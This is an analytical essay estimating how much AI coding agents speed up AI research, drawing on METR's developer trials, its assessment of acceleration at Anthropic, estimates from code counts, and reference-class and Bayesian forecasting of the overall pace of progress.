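Agents can also look for errors in the layers beneath their own code, which a framework cannot do. In the best-known example, from the NanoGPT speedrun, the compiled code silently ignored a setting in the training program called `window_size`. In attention code like McCormick's (2026) example, a setting with this name controls a sliding window, which limits how far back each token can look. Human contributors had missed the problem for months. According to METR, Station, an AI system from Dualverse AI, found it.

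METR does not explain why the compiled code ignored the setting. A compiler can cause this kind of fault by reading a value once and building it into the compiled program as a constant, so that changing the number in the source code has no effect.

The false conclusions may matter more than the lost speed. Suppose the two researchers studying sparse attention try windows of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens in a program that ignores the setting. All three runs give the same accuracy, apart from random variation, so the researchers conclude that window size makes no difference and perhaps drop the idea. They could catch the error by repeating the runs with the same random seed, because exactly equal results would be suspicious, but people rarely check a setting that appears to work.

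Frameworks produce the same kind of fault. In PyTorch versions 1.6 to 1.8.1, an attention layer set to omit its bias terms, which are constants added to a calculation, omitted them at its input but kept them at its output. Version 1.9 fixed this after nearly a year. *Debugging story* describes how PyTorch developers traced a model's garbage text to wrong numbers from the compiler, then added a test to catch the fault if it returned. A permanent test protects every later user, whereas a fault found by an agent is caught for only one project unless someone reports it.

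Station's discovery is a single case, and Station's developers built it for research and optimisation, not as a general coding assistant. A person shares the credit for the record, and nobody has published how closely people directed the work or how many attempts failed, so it is hard to know how much credit the system deserves.

Other evidence suggests the ability is general. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes TransFuzz, a tool that uses a language model to learn patterns from 7,466 past PyTorch issues and look for similar faults elsewhere. It found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch 2.6 and 2.7. More than half involved interactions between functions, so testing each function alone would miss them. Only four were classed as wrong outputs, while seven were wrong messages and fourteen were functions that did not work as expected. Claude Opus 4.7 is also listed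 as a co-author of Hugging Face's correction to its token count.

A researcher who doesn't know how PyTorch copies its workers can ask an agent to trace where the random numbers come from, which weakens Spolsky's argument that code generation saves no time on learning. But the researcher must suspect a problem or tell the agent to look for faults routinely.

### When checking uses up the saving

Whether a tool saves time depends on what checking and missed errors cost:

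$$\text{net time saved} = W - C - pL$$

Here $W$ is the writing time saved, $C$ is the time spent checking, $p$ is the probability that an error survives the check, and $L$ is the time lost when one does. People make mistakes too, so $p$ should be the additional risk compared with writing the code by hand.

Suppose a researcher has a slow but trusted version of sparse attention and asks an agent for a fast one. Writing it by hand would take twelve hours and using the agent takes two, so $W$ is 10 hours. Running both versions on the same data and comparing the outputs takes an hour. If a 2% chance of a missed error remains, and such an error would waste a forty-hour week, the net saving is $10 - 1 - 0.02 \times 40$, or 8.2 hours.

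Suppose the researcher asks for a script that scores the models' answers, and has no existing results to check its output against. Writing it by hand would take three hours, and the agent needs half an hour of attention, so $W$ is 2.5. The researcher reads the code for half an hour and finds nothing wrong. If the chance of a missed error is 10%, the net saving is $2.5 - 0.5 - 0.1 \times 40$, a loss of two hours. Spending another hour checking the script against examples scored by hand might cut the risk to 2%, and using the agent would then save only 0.2 hours.

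The loss is also hard to notice. Nine times out of ten, the quick check saves the researcher two hours. The tenth time, the researcher loses a week and may never trace the loss back to the script. People who judge a tool by how most tasks went will think it helps.

In the earlier example of a forty-hour week, three hours of checking lowered the labour speedup from 1.94x to 1.69x. Suppose there is also one additional undetected error in every block of work that used to take four weeks, and each error adds 20 hours of labour. That adds five hours to each original week's work, and the speedup falls to 1.40x. This calculation leaves out the GPU time wasted by failed runs.

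For frameworks, $C$ and $p$ are usually tiny, because a researcher who calls `backward()` relies on PyTorch's tests and on millions of earlier uses. An AI-written function starts without that history. Agents may also reduce the work of checking, though, because they write tests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* cites a finding that agents had contributed to testing in about 60% of the projects that adopted them. But an agent that writes both a function and its test may build the same misunderstanding into both.

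### Plain PyTorch as the reference

To check their code, people who write fast GPU kernels tend to keep a simple PyTorch version too and compare the two numerically. In July 2026 Yang, a PyTorch developer, suggested that agents make it practical to do the same for an entire training step.

*Llm.🔥*, a GPT-2 training program with hand-written kernels, shows why a check is needed. On Apple's chips, one kernel read from the wrong kind of memory and received only zeros, so attention gave equal weight to every word, but nothing crashed. The programmer describes the result as "a valid-looking model that learns nothing". Comparing the kernel's output with that of a plain version would have exposed the fault at once.

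In Yang's recipe, the researcher writes the model in ordinary PyTorch and leaves the gradients to automatic differentiation. An agent then writes a separate version with explicit forward and backward calculations and optimises it for speed. The agent is writing out gradients, a task that frameworks had automated for researchers. Yang's reason is that automatic differentiation hides most of the computation in a large training run, making it hard for people to debug or optimise. Compilers can rewrite the hidden part by searching for known patterns, but a small change to the code may stop an optimisation from applying.

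The two versions can diverge, so the recipe needs a verifier. The simplest is a test that both versions give bit-for-bit identical numbers. In the one-parameter model from the start, automatic differentiation gives a gradient of −4 when $\theta$ is 1, $x$ is 2 and $y$ is 3. Suppose the agent forgets to multiply by $x$ and writes $2(\theta x - y)$. Its answer is −2, so the test fails. But if the only test uses $x = 1$, the two formulas agree and the test misses the error.

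Yang instead proposes recording both programs as graphs of operations and checking that the graphs are equivalent. That would catch the missing $x$ whatever the test data. But a graph check is harder to build, and optimised code often merges operations that the plain version keeps separate. A merged multiplication and addition also rounds differently, so an exact numerical test would reject correct code. Yang's solution is to supply a plain PyTorch version of each merged operation, which adds reference code that somebody has to write and maintain.

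He doesn't claim that the recipe suits everyone, because how quickly researchers get experimental results matters most. A small project that runs well enough in plain PyTorch doesn't need a second version.

The verifier also requires the agent's code to reproduce any mistake in the reference. If the reference averages the micro-batch averages during gradient accumulation, the agent's version has to do the same to pass. Automatic differentiation would not help, since it would correctly differentiate the wrong loss. The researcher would still have to run a full batch and notice that the numbers differ.

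## What has been measured in AI research so far

The conclusion that AI coding assistance will not make the pace of progress jump no longer has to rest on the effects of past machine learning frameworks. People have timed programmers with and without AI, counted the software they ship, and spent eleven weeks inside an AI company looking for a change in its pace. The timed experiments have proper control groups but cover only a small part of research. The conclusion is about the progress of whole laboratories, and nobody can rerun a laboratory's work without AI for comparison.

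### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The best-known experiment found that AI made experienced developers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 developers between February and June 2025. The developers chose 246 tasks from mature projects they had worked on for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

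The measured task speedup was 0.84x, while the developers themselves would have reported 1.25x. This falls short of past tooling shifts, since frameworks clearly saved their users time on gradients. But the setting was hard for AI, because the projects were large and had high standards, and the developers knew the code well and had only moderate experience with AI tools. A researcher writing a new training script for a single experiment is in nearly the opposite position. The tools tested are also long out of date. The gap between perceived and measured speed is less dated, and it is a reason to discount what people say about their own speed.

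### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (a 1.22x speedup) and 4% less for the new ones (1.04x). Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

METR does not trust these numbers, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

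Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide a speedup. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The ten tasks take 56 hours by hand and 38 with AI, a speedup of 1.47x. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured speedup is 1x. METR concluded that developers were probably faster than in early 2025 and that its trial probably understated the gain, but that the data were very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The result is compatible with AI being no more useful than a framework, or far more useful.

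One way to avoid the refusals is to let everyone use AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design from November. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which adapts an already trained model. They used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speedup of 1.8x.

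The pilot compares one model with a later one, so it doesn't show how much Opus 4.6 helped compared with no AI. The task also suits agents unusually well because its score is a measured time. If jobs like it fill a fifth of a researcher's week, a 1.8x task speedup gives an overall labour speedup of only 1.10x. Even so, the result goes beyond the precedents in one respect, because the record of frameworks contains no evidence that a new version of PyTorch made its existing users nearly twice as fast at a job they could already do.

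### Asking people instead

Surveys reach people who won't join a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. METR asked how much more value they were creating with AI, as well as how much time they saved, because AI changes which tasks people take on.

METR (2026) used transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code in January to estimate how long their tasks would have taken without it. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, with some sign that people who ran several agents at once saved more. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and considers the true productivity gain substantially lower.

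AI companies also survey their own staff. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on such a survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options, question framing, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. The summary had also counted a missing response as negative. By spring, the company's surveys were being cited for the opposite conclusion, with staff reporting a median gain of 4x.

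If a 4x gain means a labour speedup, it would have to apply to meetings and thinking as well as coding, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls very unlikely.

### Writing code and shipping it

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked what happens to code after it is written. They combined public GitHub records from more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on when those developers adopted AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similar developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. As a placebo test, they ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI.

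Their measures run from typing to publishing. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, a pull request asks for a finished change to be merged into a project, and a release is a version published for users. The table gives the level of each after developers had adopted completion, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone:

| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
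| Files touched | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

This pattern of a large gain at one stage and a modest one at the end is what the precedents would suggest. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to people having to review and release what the agents write. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which makes the two strong complements. In a simple case with equal weights and one stage, that elasticity means 2.8 times as much code yields 1.24 times as much output, and even unlimited code yields only 1.26 times as much.

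The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in some of the biggest marketplaces, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. Either the additional apps are poor, or users take time to find them.

The data cover public projects, measure quality only indirectly and leave out software that companies write for themselves, such as a laboratory's research code. That code can be put to use more quickly, because a better training method can go straight into the company's next model, whereas an app has to find customers. The 1.3x figure is therefore a reason not to rely on counts of code, but a poor estimate of how much agents contribute to AI research.

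### Eight times as much code

One early estimate for a laboratory nonetheless started from a count of code. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24, but said this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what the figure would imply. The conclusions are his own, and others at METR disagree.

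Kwa models research output as a product of code and all other work. If researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time on coding, and they now write $M$ times as much code without doing more of anything else, their output rises by a factor of $M^\beta$. If $M$ is 8 and $\beta$ is one half, output rises 2.83x. The result changes little if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. For example, if the two are strong complements, coding must have become about 23 times faster for researchers to write eight times as much code. They spend the time this frees on other work, and output rises 2.75x.

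Kwa worries most that AI may mainly speed up low-stakes code and write more lines for the same job. The first problem alone would lower the estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x. Both together would lower it to about 2x, if AI writes 1.83 times as many lines, as a rough estimate from METR's first trial suggests. Kwa settles on about 2.5x, which excludes any help with work other than coding.

Two things suggest a lower number. First, Kwa assumed that coding takes half of the week, which is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With the 30% that building took in the worked example, the result is $8^{0.3}$, or 1.87x. Second, his formula would turn the GitHub developers' 17.3 times as many lines into 4.2 times as much output, far more than their releases showed. Anthropic's staff surely write less throwaway code than the average GitHub user, but the comparison shows how inaccurate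 it can be to estimate output from lines of code.

Even the full 2.83x would not double the pace of progress. Applied to labour with Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55, it would make software progress 1.77x faster. If software accounts for half of all progress, progress overall would be about 1.39x faster.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the most direct test of C so far. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evidence also included forecasts of a future model's results and Anthropic's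 own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, and Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI, which also covers its unreleased models. In the main public measurement, METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

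That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in METR's preferred analysis. Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x and offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's trend the better guide. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it.

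METR guessed that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to say when redactions affected its findings, so readers know that the attribution has support they cannot see. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so that evidence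 was not decisive.

Anthropic itself told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveat that the true figure might exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. These small differences matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low.

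Taken at face value, a doubled pace far exceeds anything in the precedents. In the worked example, the framework sped up overall progress 1.04x and the agent sped it up 1.20x. Only METR's lowest figure, 1.1x, is in that range, and it matches the case of a tool that frees 30% of researchers' time. Some well-informed people had expected much less than a doubling before the report came out. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had modelled the question in detail, had forecast a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

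### From a doubled pace to a labour speedup

Cotra, who now works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted parts, asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be for the whole company to progress twice as fast. Her calculation runs the usual formula backwards, with an assumption at every step:

1. *AI has doubled the pace of overall progress.* She takes the index as a fair measure of capability and credits AI with most of the acceleration.
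2. *Only software has sped up.* Training computing grows as before, so software has to supply the entire gain. If software normally supplies a share $s$ of progress, doubling the total requires software progress to go $1 + 1/s$ times faster. That is 3x if the share is a half and 2.5x if it is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x to allow for doubt about the first step.
3. *Labour and experiment computing matter equally, and only labour has sped up.* Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of 2x to 3x, which is 4x to 9x.
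4. *Ideas get harder to find.* Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup needed today is higher than the one that first doubled the pace. She puts it at perhaps 10x.

She doubts that Anthropic could have matched a labour speedup of this size by hiring any number of people.

The growth equation from earlier can be used to check the fourth step. To keep software growing $x$ times as fast as before, research input must be $x(A/A_0)^b$ times what it would have been at the old pace, where $A/A_0$ is the same ratio for software efficiency. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year, $b$ is 1 and the pace has doubled. After five months, software is 1.58 times ahead, so research input must be 3.2 times what it would have been, which requires a 10x labour speedup. Cotra's figure therefore fits a few months of doubled software progress. After a year, the required speedup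 would be 36x, which even enthusiasts don't claim. If the faster pace has lasted since October 2025, something other than labour must have helped, or ideas get harder to find more slowly than $b = 1$ implies.

Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12x from internal models, which is close to the calculated estimate. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because developers can misjudge their own speedup, as those in METR's first trial did by a factor of about 1.5. A calculation that could easily have come out at 4x or 36x will also often land near some survey answer by chance.

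### Computing for experiments

The third step squares the software speedup because it assumes that computing for experiments stays on its earlier trend. Tadepalli expects a company to buy computing in proportion to its researchers' speed, and he points out that METR's finding covers computing for training, not for experiments. If the two inputs did rise together, labour would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale under his exponents. Applied to METR's 80%, that would attribute 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to added chips.

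The argument depends on the unit cost of computing staying about the same no matter how much research uses. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, since a company that wants more chips for experiments has to buy them or take them from training and customers. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic would have added less computing, and AI would deserve more of the credit.

Whoever gets the credit, the labour speedup needed to explain the data falls sharply. The table repeats the first three steps of Cotra's calculation under other assumptions, with software supplying half of ordinary progress and labour and computing weighted equally:

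| Overall pace | Part of the gain due to AI | Experiment computing | Software pace due to AI | Labour speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | all | as before | 3x | 9x |
| 2x | 80% | as before | 2.6x | 6.8x |
| 2x | 80% | rises with labour | 2.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.4x | 80% | as before | 1.64x | 2.7x |
| 1.4x | 80% | rises with labour | 1.64x | 1.6x |
| 1.1x | 80% | as before | 1.16x | 1.3x |

Kwa's 2.5x estimate from counting code is close to two of these rows, and the 1.67x implied by OpenAI's survey of its staff is close to a third. The 9x in the top row requires every uncertain assumption to push the estimate in the same direction. A labour speedup of 2x to 3x looks more likely than Cotra's 10x, though it would still be about twice what any plausible framework achieved.

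### Did the change come from AI at all?

METR's slopes could also have changed for a reason unrelated to coding agents. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in November, in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI had a similar break in 2024, when its scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast. This happened around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that break, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such break in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning a year later.

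The all-developer figure of 1.4x fits this account. If OpenAI's models were already improving faster before October 2025, including them makes the earlier trend steeper and the later change smaller. The account also explains why the faster pace has lasted, since OpenAI's rate of improvement stayed high after its own speed-up. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, yet by nostalgebraist's reading of the sparse data, progress in its models has sped up only once.

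A similar shift in the mix of companies can distort outside benchmarks too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic at about 10x. The total sped up largely because Anthropic made up a growing share of it.

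Another possibility is a single jump instead of a faster trend. Claude Mythos belongs to a larger family of models than Claude Opus, and its scores were unusually high. Mowshowitz writes that, with only the public models, one could argue for a jump at Mythos with the same rate of progress before and after it. The internal models in METR's data rule that out, but they don't rule out a jump combined with a faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well.

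The jump and the reasoning account both weaken the case that AI caused a full doubling, but neither explains why METR, which saw the internal evidence, still credited AI with most of the current acceleration. A reader who trusts METR's judgment can lean towards its 80% figure, but on the published data alone, AI's share could be well under half.

### Tasks with clear answers

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. Anthropic based its index on Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI's office tests showed that even the top models on that index can fall short on real work. If Anthropic's models have improved at the old rate on vaguer work, the overall rate of progress has less than doubled, and Cotra's calculation starts from too high a number.

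METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results on a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

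The focus on clear tasks is less of a problem for the claim that research has sped up than for generalizing a measured doubling to other companies and other kinds of score. The NanoGPT records suggest that much progress needs little judgment, which supports the claim of a speedup. But Anthropic had just overtaken its rivals when METR examined it, and a laboratory at that point is likely to show a faster pace than a typical one.

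## Combining precedent and measurement in a forecast

In the worked example, a framework makes progress 1.04 times as fast. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is about 2x, most of it due to AI. A forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each figure. A common method is to start from the outcomes of similar cases and adjust for what is specific to the new one.

### Starting from similar cases

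In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team that was writing a high-school textbook on judgment and decision-making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the book would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox had been optimistic too, but he now recalled that about 40% of such teams never finished and that the rest took seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished the book eight years later.

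Kahneman and Amos Tversky used “inside view” for a forecast from the details of the case at hand, and “outside view” for a forecast from how similar cases turned out. *Beware the ‘inside view’* recommends using the outside view as a baseline and then adjusting it. For example, if all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York, your best guess at her height is the average for women there. If you then learn that her son is the star of his school basketball team, your guess should be higher.

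A researcher who predicts a tenfold speedup after an impressive week with a coding agent is taking the inside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* describes how people tend to treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, a bias that arguing from precedent corrects for.

Forecasting from precedent works best with plenty of data. Collins's *The outside view* describes a database of major construction projects built by Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher. Planners have used it to adjust cost estimates for London's Crossrail and the Edinburgh tram. Machine learning has had only a few tooling shifts, and nobody measured how any of them affected the pace of research.

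### Which cases count as similar

The outside view depends on which past cases the forecaster counts as similar, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by an experienced forecaster, illustrates this with the question of how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. Men in North Korea live to 68 on average, but Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Other possible classes are dictators of small countries and dictators of small nuclear powers, though the second has few if any members besides Kim. The essay argues that every choice of class relies on some model of what matters. For AI, its guess is that the economist Robin Hanson would pick supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky might pick the evolution of intelligence.

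According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistics can reduce the problem of choosing a reference class for someone who makes many predictions at once, but not for a single prediction. A forecast of what coding agents will do to AI research is a single prediction. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023), Kahneman deferred to Flyvbjerg on how to choose a class, and guessed that Flyvbjerg would advise trying more than one and thinking harder if the results differ.

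For AI coding assistance they do disagree. The next table applies three reference classes to the forty-hour week from earlier, with labour and computing weighted equally, experiment computing fixed and software supplying half of overall progress:

| Reference class | Effect on the forty-hour week | Labour speedup | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning frameworks | Six hours of chores get 10x faster | 1.16x | 1.04x |
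| Programming tools in general | All 12 hours of building get 5x faster | 1.32x | 1.07x |
| Automation of whole occupations | Building, running and analysing (28 hours) need no human time | 3.33x | 1.41x |

The second row is generous. Moving from machine instructions to high-level languages may have made programming five times faster, but most tools in that class, such as linters, sped it up far less. The third row treats agents like the electronic computer, which took over the entire job of the people, also called computers, who did arithmetic by hand for laboratories and observatories.

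Using programming tools in general as the reference class hardly changes the forecast, because even a very good programming tool doesn't affect 70% of the week. Using the automation of occupations changes it a lot, but that class fits only if agents take over running and analysing experiments, which is disputed. Choosing frameworks as the reference class therefore means accepting P3, the premise that AI coding assistance is the same kind of tool, while choosing occupations means rejecting it.

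Precedent is a weaker guide when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. TensorFlow, PyTorch and GPU libraries all did a fixed job and stayed the same when someone trained a better model with them. A coding agent can do many kinds of task, and it improves when its underlying model does. The argument from precedent is therefore closer to an analogy than to a reference-class forecast, and deserves less confidence than Flyvbjerg's figures for railways.

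### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule combines an uncertain starting point with new evidence. The forecaster gives each hypothesis a prior (its probability before the evidence) and a likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true). Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the products to add up to 100% gives the updated probabilities.

A forecast could compare three hypotheses about how much AI has sped up overall progress at a leading laboratory: under 1.1x, 1.1x to 1.5x, and above 1.5x. The priors and likelihoods here are illustrative. Someone who relies on machine learning frameworks as the precedent might assign priors of 70%, 25% and 5%. Someone who also gives weight to the automation of occupations might assign 40%, 40% and 20%.

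The recent measurements have a likelihood of 0.1 if AI sped up progress by less than 1.1x, 0.4 if the speedup was between 1.1x and 1.5x, and 0.5 if it was above 1.5x. The first is low because something else, such as a late benefit from reasoning models, would then have to explain most of Anthropic's faster pace, which is possible but unlikely. A speedup above 1.5x fits METR's central estimate best, but it fits less well with the 1.4x that METR found across all developers, so its likelihood is only slightly higher than that of the middle range.

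For the framework prior, the products are 0.07, 0.10 and 0.025, which add up to 0.195. Dividing each by that total gives the "after" column:

| Speedup of overall progress | Likelihood | Framework prior | After | Mixed prior | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.1x | 0.1 | 70% | 36% | 40% | 13% |
| 1.1x to 1.5x | 0.4 | 25% | 51% | 40% | 53% |
| Above 1.5x | 0.5 | 5% | 13% | 20% | 33% |

Both forecasters now think a speedup of 1.1x to 1.5x is most likely, and they give it almost the same probability. They still disagree about the extremes. One forecaster puts the chance of a speedup above 1.5x at about one in eight, while the other puts it at about one in three, a big difference to anyone deciding how urgently to prepare.

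More evidence of the same kind would bring the two forecasters closer together only slowly. The likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.5 are so close that the measurements barely distinguish a moderate speedup from a large one, so each forecaster's prior still largely determines the balance between those two. The measurements are much stronger evidence against a very small speedup. If an equally informative and fully independent study of another laboratory found the same thing, the framework forecaster would move to 12%, 67% and 21%, and the other to 3%, 54% and 42%.

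Several accounts of the same finding should count as one piece of evidence. METR's finding reached many people through an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and through newsletters by Lorica and Mowshowitz. A forecaster with the framework prior who instead counted METR's report and these three accounts as separate evidence would cut the chance of a speedup under 1.1x from 36% to below 1%.

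The likelihoods are also judgments, especially as outsiders cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A sceptic who thought the doubled slope was mostly a benchmark effect might use 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 instead. Combined with the framework prior, these give 64%, 30% and 6%, which is close to the prior.

### What to keep from the precedents

Earlier tools are a better guide to how the gains from AI coding assistance will spread through research than to how large they will be.

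Bottlenecks will probably keep moving, as they did when frameworks automated gradient computation and left researchers to do the rest. Engineers at Anthropic now mostly direct and review code instead of typing it, so review speed matters more than it used to. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks. A forecaster should still expect whichever work remains slow to take up a growing share of working time.

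Adoption also takes time, though much less than it did for frameworks, which researchers took most of a decade to adopt. Anthropic reports that coding agents now work on more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as they did in late 2025, and that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The leading laboratories have already been through most of this change, so their future gains have to come mainly from better models and better ways of using them. Elsewhere, adoption should bring gains even if models stop improving.

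Automation also creates work. When machines took over arithmetic, some of the people who had done it became programmers. Frameworks let many more people train networks, which created a lot of tuning and debugging work. People now have to write precise task descriptions for agents, build tests and check results. Forecasts that count the automated hours as savings without subtracting this new work will overestimate the time saved.

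The framework's gain was small because the chores it helped with took up only 15% of the week. Agents already help with much more than that, so their gain need not be as small. It may also come more than once, because companies keep replacing the model inside the agent.

The opposite mistake, extending a short trend too far, is just as easy to make. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation from METR's report implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation by Benjamin Todd that extends Anthropic's internal figures and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. Both projections hold only if the tool keeps improving fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. On the earlier rough estimate, it was improving much too slowly for that as of April 2026. The data may have changed since, but a trend of about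 a year is too short to settle whether the tool will improve fast enough.

### A university group and a leading laboratory

Two groups using the same agent should expect different gains, because they differ in how much computing they have and how much they can spend on the agent.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five researchers from leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The researchers guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make overall progress 2 to 20 times faster. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. They also expected small experiments to benefit more than large ones, because writing the code is most of the work in a small experiment, and people usually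 debug large ones at small scale first.

A university group mostly runs small experiments, which suggests it should gain a lot from agents. But if it is short of computing, its GPUs may be busy all the time, and faster coding would then only lengthen the queue. Agents are also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher was using $600 of model output a day in August. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $150,000, several times what a university pays a doctoral student. A group that cannot afford this will use cheaper models or use agents for fewer tasks.

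The next table gives the university group a labour speedup of 1.5x and the leading laboratory 2.5x, the middle of the 2x to 3x range that looked most likely for Anthropic. The exponents are guesses to match each situation:

| Setting | Labour exponent | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| University group, GPUs always busy | 0.3 | 1.13x |
| University group, GPUs often waiting for code | 0.7 | 1.33x |
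| Laboratory, experiment computing as before | 0.5 | 1.58x |
| Laboratory, experiment computing rises with labour | 0.5 | 2.5x |

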